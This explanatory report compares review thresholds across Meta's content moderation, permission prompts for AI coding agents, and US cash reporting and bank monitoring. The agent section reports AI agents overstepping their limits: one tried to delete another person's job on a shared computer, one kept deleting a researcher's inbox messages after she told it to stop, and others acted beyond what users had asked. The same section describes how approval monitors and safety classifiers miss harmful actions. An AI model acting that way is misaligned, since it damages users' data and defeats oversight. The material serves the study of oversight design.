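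Meta reported in the same document that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter. Violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. A higher removal threshold should produce roughly these results. They don't show that Meta's decisions became more accurate, because a company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve. Meta attributed the increases partly to more people sharing such posts, so the new rules may not explain all of the rise.

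In the January announcement, Meta also said it would replace fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The Board asked Meta to compare the speed and accuracy of notes with those of fact-checkers in cases where false information could endanger the public. In late 2025, Meta was still assessing whether the comparison was feasible.

### Where ranking by harm goes wrong

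Ranking posts by likely harm is hard to improve on when reviewers can see only a small fraction of them, as the comparison of A and B shows. But the results depend on estimates of reach and severity, and both are less reliable than they appear when multiplied together.

Reach is hard to predict because a few posts get most of the attention. Suppose 10,000 posts each look likely to get about 100 views, and one of them goes on to get a million. The average is then about 200 views, so all 10,000 get a low rank, including the one that goes viral. Meta can limit the damage by ranking posts again as views come in. If it did so when a post reached 10,000 views, a reviewer could see the viral post after 1% of its eventual audience had. This works only if reviewers are free when the rank changes.

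Severity is a policy judgment. Meta's framework ranks its rules by potential harm, and puts hate speech ahead of spam, for instance. Few people would object to that order, but to multiply severity by reach, Meta must also decide whether one view of hate speech is as bad as ten views of spam or a thousand. Changing that ratio would reorder the queue as much as changing the software's accuracy would. Meta doesn't publish its ratios.

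The formula also treats a post's harm as proportional to its audience. A threat against one person can do nearly all its damage when that person reads it, and yet post E came last in the table even with ten times the severity of post A. A better formula adds a term for harm to the target that doesn't depend on the audience:

expected harm = p × (d + s × v)

If Meta valued a credible threat at d = 500,000, post E would score about 350,000 and rank above post B. Giving priority to posts about suicide or terrorism, as Meta says it does, has a similar effect for those subjects. For other subjects, Meta's preferred measure of success, prevalence, encourages neglect. Prevalence is the share of all views that are views of violating posts, so a threat seen by three people barely affects it. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) call it the best answer to how safe the platform is. Reserving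 a fixed part of reviewers' time for reports from people who say they are the target would protect such cases from being repeatedly outranked by posts with higher scores.

It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post, which loses some of its audience in the meantime, but it can't undo 56 million views of an intimate video. The Board's advice to hide suspected severe violations during review, whatever the account's status, follows from that difference.

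The most serious problem is that "importance" can come to mean importance to the company. In cross-check, Meta gave its highest sensitivity rating to accounts whose wrongful treatment might lead to a complaint to the chief executive. The ranker that was supposed to treat all users alike also gave the most weight to the sensitivity of the account and of the topic. Multiplying probability by harm doesn't prevent this, because the formula works the same way when the harm is upsetting an advertiser.

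The R Street Institute, a think tank, told the Board that a system like cross-check is valuable and arguably necessary, provided that it becomes far more transparent. The argument for such a system is persuasive because wrongly removing a news publisher's post during a war affects many more people than wrongly removing one from a private account. To be more transparent, Meta could rank a day's flagged posts with and without the sensitivity of the account, and publish how many posts changed places and whose they were.

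## AI agents asking permission: which actions a person must approve

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Before some actions, the software asks the user to approve or refuse, and the agent stops work until the user answers. Unlike Meta's reviewers, who judge posts by strangers, an agent's reviewer is usually the person who gave it the task.

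Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical problem. A user told an agent "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the software asks for approval, the user sees a command containing a job's name and has to know whose job it is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action.

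### How the software chooses which actions to stop

The simplest rule is to require approval for certain types of action. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code can only read files by default and needs the user's explicit approval to edit them or run commands. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to go beyond it, for example to use the network. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets the user either confirm a proposed action or take over and change its details first. An action's type is easy to check but is a crude guide to harm, because a rule based on type treats deleting a scratch file the same as deleting a customer database.

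A rule based on reversibility requires approval for actions that nobody can undo. Under Chow's rule, an error that takes a minute to reverse does little harm, so it rarely justifies a review. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check because programmers keep earlier versions and can compare them. Designers can also make more actions reversible. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the test software rolls back any command that the approver blocks. One system in the comparison, YoloFS, blocks nothing and holds the agent's file changes in a staging area for the user to inspect. However, file systems cannot recall emails or payments, and someone must notice a mistake before undoing it.

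A second model can judge the risk of each action. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and decides whether the user authorized each action. Codex has a similar feature, which changes only the reviewer and gives the agent no new permissions, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. When either system refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. In Claude Code, a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

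The agent can also stop on its own when it is unsure. This depends on the agent being unsure when it is likely to be wrong, but in the earlier experiments coding agents expected to succeed on most of the repairs they got wrong. The agent that tried to cancel the wrong job had guessed and gone ahead.

Finally, the user can give standing permission. OpenAI staff can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that infers permission rules from the user's past approvals, rejections and corrections, though its developers have yet to test it in a controlled study. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that the practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether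 it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have been tired. An agent that learned from those approvals would ask less often about actions the user had not thought about.

### How often people approve, interrupt and get asked

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed Claude Code sessions and almost a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A turn is the work an agent does from the user's message until it next stops.

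| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

The first row compares users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with about 750. The experienced users approved fewer actions one by one and interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting works only if the person is quick enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting messages from a researcher's inbox and did not stop when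 she told it to.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Anthropic reported that the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but independent data suggest the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These programmers are early adopters working on public projects, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so neither result is clearly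 wrong. A company that wants to rely on its agent's questions as a safeguard should first count them in its own logs.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back on about 46% of turns after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Programmers evidently check a lot, and they mostly check results, which is sensible when the work can be undone.

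Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of all actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, with a lower share for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Claude, the company's own model, classified each action without seeing the rest of the system. It sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a person involved are probably lower. The 0.8% is a share of all actions, including many repetitive file edits by coding agents, and an agent that handles payments or correspondence would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

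*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI to show how the choice of rule changes the number of approval requests.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox, approved by the reviewing model | 713 |
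| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With the reviewing model, only three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox went to a person, who would otherwise have received all of them. OpenAI describes this as a roughly 200-fold reduction and notes that the ratio depends on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

### Approval fatigue in numbers

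Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and the user spends ten seconds approving each one, or about 33 minutes a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user sees one every five days, among about a thousand harmless ones. Over 250 working days, the user spends about 139 hours on 50,000 requests, 50 of which are harmful.

Approval fatigue means that people who see many requests for approval start to accept them without reading. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary systems, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and one that sends five hundred. The second nominally has more human oversight, but its reviewer may approve, without reading it, a harmful request that the first system's reviewer would have read.

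High approval rates alone prove little about fatigue, though developers often cite them as evidence of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and the company had earlier reported 93%. But in the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99%. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires testing them with requests they should refuse.

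Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people catch dangerous permission requests. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

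At those rates, someone who answered 200 requests in one sitting would refuse about 8% of the harmful ones, or four of the 50 in a year. Each would have taken about 35 hours of approving. Chow's rule needs a small change to allow for this. Let p now be the chance that an action is harmful and s the share of harmful requests that the person refuses, with c and r still the costs of an error and a review. Ignoring harmless actions that the person refuses by mistake, asking is worthwhile when

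p × s × c > r.

At 60 dollars an hour, ten seconds of a user's time costs about 17 cents. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the user refuses every harmful one, asking saves money when a harmful action costs more than about 170 dollars. If the user refuses only 8% of them, a harmful action has to cost more than about 2,100 dollars. A rule that stops every command for approval therefore makes sense only where a typical harmful action is expensive, or where people read the requests much more carefully than these testers did.

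Real users might well do so. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk. Those who answered more than 50 requests may also have been the fastest to click, in which case tiredness would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which is harder to blame on fatigue. Cutting the number of requests would not alone have made them good reviewers. One likely cause is that requests are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files (some reports fell into both groups).

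### A trial with people outside software

Yan tested three ways of asking permission on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised an imaginary AI assistant through a day of 18 actions, described on screen in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

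| | Approve every action | A model chooses what to ask about | The user's own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, with setting the rules |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The standing rules did worst. Participants set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until the action came up. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

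Yan describes this as a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. Part of the difference in approval rates arises because people didn't see requests they had ruled out, for example requests to read private information if they had chosen "never" for it. That can't explain why a lower share of actions was blocked overall, because that share includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so assignment was not fully random. Participants also had to set their rules before seeing the assistant do anything, and might have chosen differently after a week of use.

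The middle column is a fairer test of asking for fewer approvals. The model sent participants all seven overreach actions and dropped eight harmless requests, so they saw the same overreach with fewer distractions. They spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for people asked to approve every action, but blocked slightly less overreach, a difference small enough to be chance. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so we can learn little from these results about a day with 200. The experiment does suggest that spending longer on each request doesn't automatically lead to better decisions.

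Blocking every action that goes beyond the user's request isn't necessarily the right goal. Among people who had to review each action, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind.

### Asking often or asking rarely

The comparisons between asking about nearly everything and letting a model filter the requests first mostly favour the filter.

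| Measure | Person approves each request | Model filters first | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for the user per 10,000 actions | 720 | 3 | OpenAI |
| Dangerous commands blocked in the tester study | 13.6% | 89% | Anthropic |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user hadn't asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% | Anthropic |
| Overreach blocked in the simulated day | 60% | 54% | Yan |

The first three rows come from companies measuring their own products, and Anthropic published its figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its flagged sessions are the weakest evidence because the company's safety system had already picked them out and another model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people who approved each action by hand may have been working on riskier systems. The tester study is much stronger because the people and the classifier judged the same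 commands.

Only Yan's row is independent, and it shows no benefit from filtering beyond the time saved. Yan's model could only pass an action to the participant, so people made the final decision on every overreach action, whereas Anthropic's classifier refuses dangerous actions itself. The gain in the tester study came from taking the decision away from people, so it does not show that people decide better when asked less often.

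One comparison suggests that people look more carefully at rarer and broader questions. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Refusing a plan often means wanting a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care. But a plan is written in ordinary language and comes when it is still easy to change course. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

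A filter also misses some actions it should catch. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two passes, and the figures for each show the trade-off in setting the threshold.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
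|---|---|---|
| First pass alone (quick and cautious) | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes (the second rechecks what the first flagged) | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second pass releases about 810 harmless actions and one harmful one for every 10,000 actions. A person who checked each released action for ten seconds would work for more than two hours, see one harmful action, and might well approve it.

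A person's time looks much better spent on a narrower group of cases, dangerous actions that the user may not have agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Learning to defer sends cases like this to a person, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to guess. Software could therefore ask whenever an action is clearly dangerous and the user hasn't named it, and describe the effect in words, such as "This will permanently replace the shared history. Did you mean that?" None of these studies measured how many such requests there would be.

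Asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of requests further. If the 0.8% share held among the 200 daily requests in the example, fewer than two a day would be irreversible, and reviewing each for two minutes would take under four minutes a day. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, regardless of the classifier's output, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually reads every request.

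A company could measure its own value of s by repeating the tester study on a small scale. It would occasionally show employees a dangerous request that cannot run, even if approved, and record how many refuse it. No developer's published figure can supply this value for the company's own staff and kind of work.

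## Cash reporting and bank monitoring: customers who learn the threshold

A bank's customers can find out where a threshold is and change their behavior in response, so a threshold that worked on last year's transactions may miss people this year. Most of the cases so far don't have this problem, since a mammogram, for example, looks the same whatever cutoff a hospital uses.

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US banks, casinos and money services businesses (such as check cashers and money transmitters) must file a currency transaction report when a person's cash deposits or withdrawals total more than $10,000 in a day. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency whose database investigators can search. Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according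 to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### How much use the reports get

A transaction's amount alone triggers a report, regardless of how likely the transaction is to be criminal, so most reports describe lawful business. Institutions filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal year 2023, 62% more than in 2002. They filed 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of them.

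Opening a report is an imperfect measure of use. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none, or read the main details on the search screen without opening anything. Some agencies also search copies on their own systems. Investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important, but 90% could instead have used suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect a crime, and 64% could have done so just as efficiently.

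Few agencies track whether cash reports lead to cases. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators do, and from 2020 to 2022 about 35 of their cases a year began with a cash report. Institutions filed about 18 million reports a year around that time, so there was about one such case for every half a million reports. Counting other agencies' cases would raise this rate by an unknown amount, and the rate doesn't account for any crime that the reporting rule deters.

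Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 filings by 65%, or about 13.6 million reports. Investigators open about 6.6% of reports within five years, so the change would have removed up to about 900,000 reports that they would have opened. FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs $3.40 to file, or about $50 for each one that investigators eventually open. Several banks estimate that filing costs $10 to $81, or about $150 to $1,200 per opened report. Most agencies still oppose a change, and an estimated 76% think a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime.

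### Structuring: avoidance as a signal

Splitting up cash to avoid a report is called structuring. It has been a separate federal crime since 1986, and it is illegal even if the money is legal. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or a pattern of illegal activity exceeds $100,000 in a year.

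FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, explains that the crime of structuring can involve any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade a cash report. A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report when the sums reach $5,000. A customer who stays below the cash reporting threshold can therefore attract more attention than one who crosses it, because an ordinary cash report does not imply wrongdoing.

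Officials from most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the $10,000 threshold and change their behavior to avoid it. Many added that this makes them easier to detect in other ways. These agencies want to keep the threshold, so their account is not neutral, but investigators do use reports of structuring. They opened them through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. Wide knowledge of the threshold also helps in court, and Homeland Security investigators worried that raising it would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it.

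In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a Supreme Court majority held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, partly because people don't always do it for bad reasons. Some may simply fear that a report would lead to a tax audit. According to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, Congress responded by deleting "willfulness" from the offence's requirements. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to evade the report.

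Banks see honest people do this too. Many bank representatives told GAO that customers who dislike giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up, which may be a crime and obliges the bank to report them. FinCEN's 2025 guidance is meant to limit such reports. It confirms that a sum at or near $10,000 does not by itself require one, and that the bank must have some reason to suspect evasion.

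These honest customers make it hard to say how much criminal money bunches below the threshold. Institutions listed more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year in their reports from 2019 to 2023, and FinCEN counted over 500,000 reports of suspected structuring below the threshold in 2023. The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to Congress by a think tank that opposes the law, lists transactions below $10,000 among the reasons for filing. The cash reports can't show the bunching, because the national rule requires no report on a sum below the threshold.

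### Changes in 2025 and 2026

FinCEN has lowered the cash reporting threshold for money services businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border. In 2025 it required them to report cash transactions above $200, then raised the threshold to $1,000 after public criticism and a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The current order covers parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027. It applies to transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, and FinCEN is encouraging reports on any that look structured to stay under $1,000, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. The order should also let FinCEN see how many transactions in those areas fall just below $10,000.

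The national threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, but Treasury was considering raising it. In June, House Republicans asked for an increase (Orrick, 2026), and in July FinCEN's director told lawmakers that officials might act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Congress.wiki's *Streamline Act* describes a Senate bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also suggested considering how long a bank has known a customer, which is harder for the customer to change than the size of a deposit.

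FinCEN has also proposed new rules for banks' own monitoring. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, the April 2026 proposal would have institutions direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. The proposal acknowledges that no institution can detect every illicit transaction. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a separate, six-year-old proposal to collect more data by lowering the threshold for recording details of cross-border transfers, Keely (2026) reported in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

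### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) gives a general theory of this problem as a game with two players. The designer publishes a rule, and then each person, knowing the rule, changes what it measures about them if the better outcome is worth the effort or expense. A designer who chooses the rule that worked best on old data will do badly, because the new data will include people's reactions to it.

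Suppose the rule sends a case to a reviewer when a number x is above a line t. If moving x down by one unit costs k and avoiding the review is worth B, a person moves when

(x − t) × k ≤ B, that is, when x ≤ t + B/k.

The designer should therefore expect everyone up to B/k above the line who wants to avoid review to turn up just below it.

For an invented example, take an online shop that pays refund claims automatically up to $100 and has a person review larger ones. Some customers inflate their claims. They can avoid review by asking for less, which costs them a dollar for each dollar they give up, and avoiding it is worth $20 to them. Honest customers claim what they are owed. The shop gets the following claims above $80 in a month:

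| Amount the customer would like to claim | Honest | Inflated |
|---|---|---|
| $80 to $100 | 300 | 10 |
| $100 to $120 | 100 | 30 |
| Over $120 | 50 | 20 |

If nobody reacted to the rule, reviewers would see 200 claims and find 50 inflated ones. But B/k is $20, so the 30 dishonest customers in the middle row cut their claims to $100, and reviewers find only 20. Those 30 customers still get about $10 less each because of the rule.

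The shop can respond by lowering the threshold by B/k, to $80. The 30 customers would now have to give up more than $20 to avoid review, so they claim in full and reviewers catch them. The ten in the top row cut their claims to $80. But reviewers also get the 300 honest claims between $80 and $100, so the total rises from 170 reviews to 500. If each review costs $10, the shop spends an extra $3,300 to save about $3,100. It would have done better to leave the threshold alone, and 300 honest customers would have had their money sooner.

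Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to calculate a nearly optimal rule when the cost of moving depends separately on where a person starts and where they end up. For costs in general, they showed that even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. They measure success by correct classification, which leaves out the trouble a stricter rule causes an honest person who has to prove something or wait.

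The law on structuring instead penalizes people for changing amounts to avoid the threshold. In the shop, a 5% chance of a $500 penalty for cutting an inflated claim to avoid review would add $25 to the expected cost of doing so. That exceeds the $20 gain, so nobody would do it, and the line could stay at $100. However, the shop would need evidence of why a customer claimed exactly $100, just as a prosecutor needs evidence of purpose. If it treated every claim near $100 as suspicious, it would again be reviewing honest people near the line.

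### Tuning a line that customers can't see

Banks also run software that looks for unusual patterns in accounts and sends alerts to analysts, as in the fraud experiments above. Regulators expect the settings to match each bank's risks, which depend on its products, locations and customers. Each bank chooses its thresholds and keeps them secret.

Banks commonly check these thresholds by above-and-below-the-line testing. Analysts review samples of alerts that barely crossed the threshold and cases that narrowly missed it, ideally without knowing which are which. The bank can raise the threshold if hardly any of the cases just above it deserve a report, and should lower it if many of those just below it do.

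Suppose the software sends an alert when a risk score reaches 70, and analysts review 200 cases from each side.

| Score | Cases a month | Reviewed | Worth reporting | Estimated total a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 74 | 800 | 200 | 4 | 16 |
| 65 to 69 | 1,500 | 200 | 1 | 7 or 8 |

At these rates, lowering the line to 65 would add 1,500 reviews a month and find seven or eight more cases, or one per 200 reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of missing a case, as in Chow's rule. The estimate is also very rough. With one case in a sample of 200, the true rate could be as high as 2.75%, or 41 missed cases a month. Because bad cases are rare, a bank needs large samples from below the line, or several months of samples, before it can conclude that it is missing few of them.

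The test can also show whether customers have learned the threshold. If the share of bad cases among those scoring 65 to 69 rises over a year while the share at much lower scores stays the same, people may be keeping their scores below the threshold. A bank that reviews only its alerts would see fewer bad cases and might conclude that crime had fallen.

Fraud and content screening have the same difficulty. When chips made counterfeit payment cards harder to use in shops, more fraud moved to online purchases, where the chip made no difference. Spammers reword their messages when a filter starts to block the old wording. Blocked cases can fall after a rule change because the rule worked, because offenders moved elsewhere, or both, and telling these apart requires checking what the rule lets through.

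### Four defences

The refund example roughly compares how much extra reviewing each defence requires. The last column shows how many more reviews the shop does for each additional inflated claim it finds, compared with a public $100 threshold.

| Defence | Reviews | Inflated claims found | Extra reviews per extra find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public line at $100 | 170 | 20 | – |
| Public line at $80 | 500 | 50 | 11 |
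| Line at $80 or $100, by coin toss each month | 345 | 45 | 7 |
| Public line at $100, plus a random tenth of claims from $80 to $100 | 207 | 27 | 6 |
| Secret line at $100, while it stays secret | 200 | 50 | 1 |

Secrecy is the cheapest defence, but it doesn't last indefinitely, because staff and software suppliers know the settings and customers notice which transactions draw questions. The evidence that it works is mostly indirect. Officials describe people adapting to a public threshold, but banks don't publish how often they adapt to a secret one.

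Random selection still works if everyone knows about it. In the table, the random checks find about four inflated claims among those below the line. They also raise the risk of being caught there, so three customers no longer think it worthwhile to cut their claims, and reviewers catch them above the line. The gain is small at a rate of one in ten, and most of the people checked are honest. But unlike the other defences, random checks give a fair estimate of how many inflated claims fall below the line even if the shop has misjudged how customers react, as the random sample does for Texas essays.

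Combining signals makes avoidance harder, because a person has to change several things at once. If the shop also looked at a second sign of inflated claims that cost $12 to hide, a customer would have only $8 left to give up, and 12 of the 30 would escape instead of all 30. But some honest claims would show the second sign too, so reviewers would see more honest claims. Investigators' experience offers some support for combining signals. Some told GAO that they start investigations more often from suspicious activity reports, which describe a pattern of behavior, than from cash reports, which depend on an amount. Part of the difference must come from bank staff having already judged the behavior suspicious.

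Changing the threshold regularly works if people can't predict the next one. In the coin-toss example, cutting a claim to $100 succeeds only half the time, so it is worthwhile only for claims up to $110. A shop that changed its threshold on a published schedule would lose most of this advantage. Changing a rule across thousands of institutions also costs much more than changing one company's settings, because they all have to update software and train staff. The border orders have changed the threshold twice since early 2025, but finding out whether this helped catch more people would require comparing transactions before and after each change.

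### Secrecy and the customer's claim to know the rule

Banks have good reason to hide their thresholds, because the people most motivated to study them are the ones the bank wants to find. In the refund example, publishing the threshold let 30 of the 50 inflated claims through. Honest customers gain much less from knowing the exact threshold, since most would not act on it.

The customers whom the software wrongly suspects gain more. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report on them, so they can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about. These limits were enough of a problem that FinCEN and the bank regulators issued a joint statement on communications with customers in September 2026, listed in NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a directory for credit union supervisors. Suspicion also drives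 some people away from banks. GAO cites a 2021 government survey in which wanting more privacy was the third most common reason people gave for having no bank account.

How much a customer can fairly demand depends on what happens when they cross the threshold. If an analyst only reviews some transactions, a secret threshold does little harm to an honest customer, provided the analyst is careful. If the bank closes the account, the loss is serious, and the customer should at least learn the general reason and be able to put their case to a person who can reverse the decision. The bank can do both without revealing the threshold. A criminal penalty needs a public rule, and the cash reporting law has one, although a person can know about the $10,000 threshold without knowing that avoiding it is a crime.

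Someone outside the bank also needs to check secret thresholds. Examiners can see the settings, but the public has little evidence of what the reporting achieves. The Cato Institute says the statistics Congress required in 2020 on how the reports are used are nowhere to be found. GAO found that the Department of Justice had begun sending Treasury an annual report, but that the second one contained no measure of what cash reports had led to. Agencies could publish how many alerts, reports and cases each kind of rule produces, and how many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong, without revealing any bank's threshold.
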